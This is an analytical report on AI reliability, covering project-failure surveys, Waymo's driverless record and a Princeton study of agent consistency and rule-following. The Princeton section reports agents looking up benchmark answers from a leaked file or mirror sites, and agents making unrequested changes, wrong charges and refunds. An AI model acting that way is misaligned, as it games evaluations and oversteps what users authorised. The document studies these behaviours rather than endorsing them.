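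The jump from 17% to 42% also depends on S&P Global's cutoff, which counts a company only if it abandoned most of its AI projects. A company that went from abandoning 49% of its projects to abandoning 51% crossed that cutoff. With the average at 46%, many companies may have been close to it, so a modest rise in abandonment could have moved a lot of them across.

S&P Global thinks companies were rushing. Respondents named confidence in accuracy as a challenge about as often as budgets (both 29%) and resistance from staff (28%). These were challenges to AI initiatives in general, so the 29% isn't the share of cancelled projects whose models were inaccurate. About a fifth said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to be cancelled or to fail, a reason unrelated to whether the model worked.

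The same survey shows how much the failure rate depends on the threshold for success. Of the organisations that had invested in generative AI, 46% saw no "strong positive impact" on any of seven business objectives, but 76% reported some positive effect on revenue growth.

### Cancelled agent projects

The research and advisory firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 (Gartner, 2025). The deadline for this forecast is still more than a year away, but people sometimes quote it as if the cancellations had already happened. Gartner's press release also describes a poll in which 3,412 webinar attendees said how much their organisations had invested in agents, but the poll did not measure cancellations.

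Gartner's stated reasons were rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. One of its analysts also criticized the agents themselves, saying in mid-2025 that the models available then could not achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time.

Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, while many of the others had renamed older products such as chatbots. The cancellation of a project that used one of these renamed products is very weak evidence about agents. Gartner still expected autonomous agents to spread despite the cancellations. In the same press release, it predicted that they would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

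In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing-technology leaders, published in October, 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents had not delivered the promised business performance. This is a survey result rather than a prediction, but an agent can fall short of a vendor's promises without being unreliable.

### More agents, flat earnings

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm, of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

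The increase is mild evidence that agents had become dependable enough for some uses at large companies, because companies have little reason to expand a tool that keeps breaking. But competition and enthusiasm can also drive spending.

Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39% in the previous year's survey, and the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

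Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but an employee who finishes a report an hour sooner adds to profit only if the company then sells more or spends less. About a fifth of respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, which reduce any gain. Small gains are also hard to see in company accounts. If a company with $1 billion in annual earnings saves $2 million with AI, its earnings rise by 0.2%, and few managers could distinguish that from the year's other changes. Even respondents who saw no effect on overall earnings reported financial effects in particular departments.

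This survey gives several failure rates for the same technology in the same months, depending on how success is defined. Six percent of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant, which gives a failure rate of 94%. The rate falls to 63% if any effect on earnings counts as success, and to 20% if success is judged by respondents' own productivity.

### How often models break

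None of these percentages measures how often models fail, or sets a useful upper limit on that rate, because a project can reach production, attract users and count as a success while its model performs badly. A survey of abandoned projects would have missed the failure of the first Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were running when researchers in Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

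Naveed and colleagues' survey of monitoring comes closer, but its 70% is the share of people who had ever encountered a problem in production, not the share of models that failed.

To estimate the rate properly, researchers would need a complete list of the models that a group of companies released in some period. They would have to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy counts as breaking, then check each model's outputs against correct answers for a fixed time. Companies would have to include the models they had stopped using and pay to label data for models that nobody had complained about.

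## Driverless cars, from demonstrations to a paid service

Driverless taxis come closer than most machine-learning products to allowing such a count. American operators must report crashes to the federal government, and in California they also report rides, miles and the number of times a car stopped for remote help. The industry has also long made forecasts with specific dates, which can be compared with what happened. In this section, "practitioners" means the engineers who build and run driverless cars.

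### Forecasts and outcomes

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Confident forecasts of a product came about 25 years later, once Google had test cars on public streets. The project later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

| Date | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
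| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project: his 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless service was open to the general public by then |
| August 2016 | Ford: a mass-produced driverless car for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford backed to build the system, closed in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: a driverless taxi service at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024 |
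| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave about 71,000 rides a day in late 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

How late these forecasts were depends on what counts as fulfilling them. Brin's was about three years late if a ride in one part of Phoenix is enough. Waymo's 2018 plan for a million rides a day was much further off. The company now gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, about 7% of that rate, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

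These forecasts are poor evidence of what the average engineer believed. People remember them partly because they failed, and most came from companies with investors to impress. Urmson's was also more a goal for his team than a prediction.

Cruise got further than most of Waymo's rivals. In 2023 it had 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That October, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is the right thing to do after almost any other collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the full video.

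When General Motors gave up on the service a year later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. As with abandoned business projects, the closure does not show how often the cars failed. Uber and Lyft had already sold their self-driving units, and Apple had dropped its car project.

### A faultless ride and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, was also too optimistic. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described riding around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car around 2014. He said the drive was perfect and that he had thought the product was very close.

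One perfect ride is weak evidence that a driverless car is reliable. Both a car that completes 90% of its rides without a fault and one that completes 99.999% will usually give a perfect ride, so seeing one favours the better car by odds of only 1.11 to 1 (0.99999 / 0.9). Someone who saw 44 perfect rides in a row could reasonably rule out the 90% car, which would do that about 1% of the time, but they still could not tell a 99.9% car from a 99.999% one.

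Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". Something that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% the third, and each takes the same amount of work. If p is the share of attempts that fail and c is the cost of one nine, the total work is

W = c · log₁₀(1/p)

By this rule, a car that works 90% of the time is a fifth of the way to 99.999%, even though the two rates differ by only about 10 percentage points.

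Karpathy thought his team had got through two or three nines of reliability in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, the four nines between 90% and 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years. A car at 90% in 2014 would therefore reach 99.999% between 2021 and 2024, about when Waymo's service was spreading beyond Phoenix. The match is weak evidence at best, since it applies one company's pace to another company's car. Karpathy was also unsure of the number of nines and did not say what counted as a failure.

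The extra nines matter because of the number of rides. At Waymo's present 500,000 a week, the failures would be:

| Rides without a failure | Failures per week |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 99.99% | 50 |
| 99.999% | 5 |
| 99.9999% | 1 every two weeks |

In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. With ten times as many rides, the company needs another nine of reliability (99.99% instead of 99.9%, for example) to keep the weekly number of failures the same. News reports of failures can therefore increase even as the cars improve. In Los Angeles County, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other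 corners of L.A. County* (2026).

Karpathy called the experience "formative" and said he was now "very unimpressed by demos". The experience shaped his expectation that AI agents would need about a decade to do an employee's work, although he has since changed his view of coding agents. He expects the gap between demonstration and product to be widest where mistakes have severe consequences, and he includes serious software because one error can expose millions of people's personal data.

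Patel questioned the comparison because self-driving engineers had spent years on basic perception and common sense, which large models now supply. Putting AI to work in a new field might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models supplied so much, since they still made many mistakes. He did accept that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, because a company can add another copy of a language model without having to build another car.

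### Why rare situations take most of the work

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), a newsletter article about figures from the state's regulator. Waymo says 270 million miles is more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime at most 900,000 miles. Its cars in California cover nearly three lifetimes of driving a week, so something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime happens to one of these cars every two or three days.

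An invented example shows how rare events come to take up most of the engineering work. Suppose a car fails on 10% of its rides. Nine common kinds of situation each cause a failure once in 100 rides, 90 rarer kinds each do so once in 10,000, and 900 very rare kinds each do so once in a million. Still rarer kinds account for the rest. Fixing the nine common kinds raises the share of rides without a failure from 90% to 99%. Reaching 99.9% takes another 90 repairs, and reaching 99.99% takes 900 more.

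If engineers had to fix each kind of failure separately, each extra nine of reliability would take ten times as much work as the last. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is fairly optimistic. It holds only if later fixes cover many situations at once, for example by improving how the car recognises road works in general instead of adding a rule for one arrangement of cones.

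Engineers also have to find rare situations before they can fix how the car handles them. A company that gives 1,000 rides a week would meet a situation that occurs once in a million rides about once every 19 years. At 500,000 rides a week, it would meet one about every two weeks. A large fleet makes faults much easier to find, but by then they can affect real passengers and other road users.

Machine learning works badly in situations for which it has very few examples. Drago Anguelov, who has led research at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that getting it to handle such situations robustly was still an open research problem. His answer was to combine machine learning with expert knowledge, much as the engineers with the language-processing model added a rule for the Egyptian president's name.

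### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American cities. Hubbard reports that it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far and 50% more than in September 2025. InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* puts the whole fleet at around 4,000 cars, about twice as many as in August 2025. Tesla, Zoox and Motional are also expanding, but InsideEVs places Waymo far ahead of them. Karpathy thinks Tesla's approach will prove easier to scale. He ran it for five years, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

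Waymo's growth has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Waymo reported just over 400,000 in February 2026, so this forecast also got the date wrong, although it was extrapolated from a working service.

There is also little sign of profit yet. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo may have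 been using cars to prepare for new areas.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares the cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

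The second percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer of these severe crashes than human drivers would have had. If 55 is 95% of the expected number, that number is about 58, and Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement. The figure for all injuries is less affected by chance because it is based on about 185 crashes, against an expected 1,026.

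An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, summarised by eWeek, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Waymo's employees wrote that study, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes. It examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo did not open its Austin service to the public until 2025, so that result is probably based on few miles.

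The institute's smaller percentage is consistent with Waymo's. It includes minor crashes, and even a perfect driver cannot avoid every rear-end collision caused by a careless motorist.

These comparisons cover only the roads where Waymo has chosen to drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are rare. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. As of March 2026, Waymo was also comparing its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways, where they have since had their most serious trouble with regulators.

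### What remote staff do

Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat was a little deceptive, because companies had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo. The Californian figures now allow a rough check of his claim.

When a Waymo car cannot determine which lane to take, for example, it can stop and send a request to remote staff, who pick the lane or draw a path. They do not normally steer. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 such stops between July and September, or about 4 per 100 rides and one every 206 miles. If each stop lasted two minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they would be getting help about 0.25% of the time.

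So Karpathy was right that people remain involved, but they are not driving the cars remotely in any ordinary sense. No one checks each decision before the car acts. The count includes only stops, so it would leave out any help given to a moving car.

How many nines Waymo has reached depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failure | Frequency | Rides without one |
|---|---|---|
| A stop for remote help | 4 in 100 rides | 96% |
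| Any collision, however slight | 1 in 20,000 rides | 99.995% |
| A crash with serious injury | 1 in 11 million rides | 99.99999% |

These figures are rough. The first two divide all the stops and the 201 collisions in California that quarter by 4.08 million rides, although some of these stops and collisions happened while the cars were empty. The third is based on the three severe crashes in Waymo's five-city data and assumes about eight miles of driving per ride, as in California. Even so, the gap between the first row and the last explains much of the disagreement about whether the technology works. The cars send requests for help fairly often, which is one way they avoid crashing.

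Help is hardest to provide when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. An average of 4 stops per 100 rides doesn't show how many cars might need help at the same time.

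Remote staff make mistakes too. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly gave the all-clear, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

### Faults that came back after a repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo cars were driving past stopped school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

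Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. The recall was a software update that it had finished installing in November. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of those months, and a car gets a citation only if somebody notices the violation. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

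Waymo's trouble with freeway road works followed a similar course. The company began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). It stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and resumed the rides in July. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

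On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, though it continued testing with people behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

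Both faults are examples of brittleness, because a competent driver has little trouble with a flashing school bus or a coned-off lane. They also affected several cars in the same way. According to Freedom Bunker, seven entered closed lanes on a single day in May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, like the X-ray models that shared a shortcut. One human driver's mistake does not usually make other drivers more likely to make it.

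Flooding is a less clear case, because human drivers also enter flooded streets. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars did so, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Most of this does not show up in the crash statistics. Waymo said that the November incidents in construction zones caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not add to its crash rate. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still do something dangerous often enough for a regulator to step in. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

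### A late success or an unfinished one

Sceptics can cite nearly every date in the table of forecasts in their support. The service also still covers only selected areas, has stopped using freeways for now, needs staff on call and belongs to a division that loses billions of dollars a year. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He meant self-driving on a scale where people no longer need a driving licence, and by that standard he is still right.

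Some of his other remarks are out of date. He described Waymo's deployment as minimal, with very few cars, and the fleet has roughly doubled since then. More importantly, the public now takes half a million driverless rides a week, and there is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. Engineers who said in 2015 that this would take much longer than five years were right, but any who said it could not be done with foreseeable technology were wrong.

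The engineers who were cautious about dates had good reason to be, because they knew how many situations a demonstration leaves out. That knowledge was much less useful for predicting whether they would be able to handle the remaining situations. It also did not help them predict how long regulators would take to grant permission, or when regulators might withdraw it. California has now withdrawn permission twice, first for Cruise's permits and then for Waymo's driving on freeways.

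Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. In 2018 it expected to get up to 20,000 from Jaguar alone in the first two years of production.

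## Language-model agents: repeated runs, reworded instructions and real work

Waymo's engineers have spent more than a decade on one task, while an agent built on a language model may handle a refund in one conversation and search the web in the next. The image classifiers and X-ray models of the late 2010s could lose much of their accuracy when conditions changed slightly. If recent agents do too, companies will have to keep checking the agents' work. In this section, "practitioners" means the people who build agents or run them in companies.

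In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a detailed study from Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026. They conclude that accuracy rose quickly over those two years while reliability improved only a little. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study does not cover the strongest agents of late 2026.

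### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. If a company runs each task five times, it gets these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97% |

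The company can find out which 20 tasks agent A fails and give them to its staff, but it cannot do that with agent B, which may fail at any task. Agent B is the better choice if right answers are easy to recognise, because the company can run it several times and keep the best result. That may work for code that has to pass a set of tests, but not for refunds, since the first run has already moved the money.

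Most benchmarks report only the average. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites earlier tests in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single runs were 25% consistent over repeated trials.

Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Agent A scores 1. Agent B would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs but about 0.49 over five, because results from a few runs are often more one-sided than the true odds.

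The first draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, even one that the agent solved four times out of five. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that lists the scores. Consistency figures quoted from the draft therefore make agents look more erratic than they were.

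### How the Princeton researchers tested agents

The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, an agent works in customer service for an imaginary airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

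The researchers planned to run every task five times under identical conditions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever the supplier allowed it. Results can still differ between runs because a server groups its calculations differently when it is busy, and the tiny rounding differences this causes can change a word.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. For example, a question about the population of a capital city became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". They also renamed database fields, changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made some of the agents' tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

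The twelve resulting measures fall under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and robustness is how much accuracy it keeps when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often it breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are.

While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that a file available to the agents contained GAIA's answers, and that some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies. Looking up the answers is a shortcut, like reading the hospital's token on an X-ray. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them.

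The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. With 26 tasks, each task counts for nearly 4 percentage points, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% could be as much as 15 points either way. The researchers also tested only one agent design (the tools and instructions around the model) per benchmark, and a different design could change the results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

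### Consistency hardly rose, but dependable success did

Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents with the same outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84, although one has 12.9% accuracy and the other 79.2%. The weaker agent is consistent mostly because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that would not rise merely because accuracy did, but as a result, a consistency score means little without the accuracy.

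Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA and an outcome consistency of 0.60. A question scores 1 for consistency if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one or four runs are correct, and 0.04 if two or three are. For the average to be 0.60, between 42% and 63% of the questions must have had mixed results. GPT-5.5 could have solved at most about 48% of all the questions in every run. A user who got a correct answer to a GAIA question could not count on getting it again.

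The τ-bench scores below allow a comparison over time. They come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% |
| Calibration (1 is best) | 0.329 | 0.728 |
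| AUC of stated confidence | 0.411 | 0.567 |

These percentages seem to come from three runs of each task (78 in total), although the study describes five. For example, 60.3% is 47 out of 78, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, any task with mixed results scores 1/9, so Claude 3 Haiku must have had seven such tasks and GPT-5.2 six. GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, was therefore consistent on one more task, a difference that could easily be chance.

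GPT-5.2 solved either 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks in all three runs. The six tasks it solved in only one or two runs account for between 6 and 12 of its 47 successes, and the remaining successes come in threes. The same reasoning gives between one and three tasks for Claude 3 Haiku. An airline looking for requests it could hand over to an agent would therefore have found at least four times as many with GPT-5.2 as with Claude 3 Haiku.

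Rabanser and colleagues are right that the newer model was still erratic on a similar number of tasks. But the phrase "only small improvements in reliability" would mislead someone who wants to know how much work an agent can now do dependably, because their measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success.

Agents also tend to take the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which matters mainly to people who audit the agents. Costs vary too. The study scores this as e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, so v is about 0.49, which means the cost of repeating one question typically varied by about half its average.

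Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Judging by the Claude 3 Haiku figures, part of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failure, since a model that usually fails a task gets the same result on most runs.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

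The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. On GAIA, scores for reworded instructions ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, which means its accuracy fell from 62.8% to about 57%. The five agents with ordinary accuracy above 60% kept between 77% and 96% of that accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

This is a real weakness, because a competent assistant would barely notice the difference between the two versions of the question about the capital city. But it is much milder than the effect of pixelation on the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Some agents in the study were still brittle to rewording, but GPT-5.5 was only slightly so. The true effect may be even smaller, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have made some of them less clear.

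Most frontier agents lost little accuracy on τ-bench when instructions were reworded. Its airline tasks allow only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request may still choose the right one. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on the wrong results. An agent that handles reworded requests well in a narrow test may therefore handle them less well in open-ended work.

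Nearly all the agents scored close to 1 when tools failed. That sounds like good news, but the test was gentle. In the published procedure, the test software made 20% of tool calls fail and then retried each one up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent had to deal with a fault only if all three retries failed:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls

An agent that made ten calls would have had only a one in five chance of meeting any fault, so high scores here are weak evidence that agents can cope when a company's real systems malfunction. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their tests of changed data formats leave out much of what happens in deployment, such as new versions of the software an agent connects to.

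### Whether stated confidence helps

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Newer models were clearly better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. Calibration scores on GAIA ranged from 0.38 to 0.97, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88.

Good calibration alone does not help users choose which outputs to check. If an agent gives 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are more likely to be wrong. They also need discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures. The study measures discrimination with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

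Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA had an AUC of only 0.57, close to chance (0.5), while GPT-5.5 had 0.76. GPT-5.2 was also close to chance on τ-bench, at 0.567.

Suppose an agent gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and an employee has time to check and correct the 20 it is least confident about. If the agent always gives its wrong answers the lowest confidence, she finds all 20 mistakes. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, she finds about four, and the total rises only to 84. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but so little checking is safe only in the first.

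The researchers asked for a confidence rating after each task because ordinary customers can also ask for one. A company could instead pay for a second model to review the work, which might better separate good answers from bad ones, but the study did not test this.

### Broken rules

Rule-following improved more than anything else in the τ-bench comparison. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 runs, while GPT-5.2 did so in four runs. The rules required an agent, for instance, to check the customer's identity and to make no changes the customer had not asked for. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models.

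At least one of GPT-5.2's four remaining breaches must have counted as high severity. The study weights low-, medium- and high-severity breaches at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and GPT-5.2's average was 0.625. But four cases are very few, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Small tests are bad at finding the catastrophic failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 78 runs has a 92% chance of missing it.

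### One error in a hundred steps

People who doubt that agents can do long tasks often make a simple calculation. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, the mistakes are independent, and any one of them ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To reach 90%, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.1% per step.

The calculation fails if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. Let e be the error rate per step, c the share of errors that the agent corrects before they do damage, and n the number of steps:

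chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. If it corrects 99% of them, the chance is 99%. An agent that gets better at correcting its errors can therefore manage longer tasks, even if it makes as many errors as before.

How many of its mistakes an agent corrects depends on the task. When a program fails its tests, the agent can clearly see that something is wrong and try again. It gets no such signal when it misreads a web page, and it may be unable to recover a file it has deleted.

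### Longer tasks and the 80% horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then runs agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and earlier measurements, the horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers its tasks too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours.

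By late 2025, agents could complete much longer tasks than someone multiplying error rates in 2024 would have predicted. But a 50% chance of success is not enough for most unsupervised work, and the horizon is much shorter at 80%. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27, which implies that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Opus 4.5 failed some fairly short tasks and completed some very long ones, which a constant error rate does not explain.

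METR fits a curve to the results that is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give b ≈ 0.58. If later models kept the same b, raising success on 27-minute tasks from 80% to 99% would require a 50% horizon of about 1,160 hours, or eight doublings from Opus 4.5. At four months per doubling, roughly the recent pace, that would take a little over two and a half years. At seven months, the pace METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, it would take more than four and a half.

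This is a rough extrapolation, since b can change from one model to the next and a few badly designed tasks could keep a score below 99% permanently. It still shows that the 50% horizon can grow fast while high reliability on much shorter tasks remains fairly far off. It also suggests that reliability on a fixed kind of task rises with capability, which the Princeton consistency score partly hides.

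### Whether enough capability makes an agent reliable

One objection to studying reliability separately is that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so developers might do better to improve accuracy and let reliability follow.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching. Below that level, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, like agents A and B. Rabanser's team adds that agents will probably stay well short of perfect scores because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

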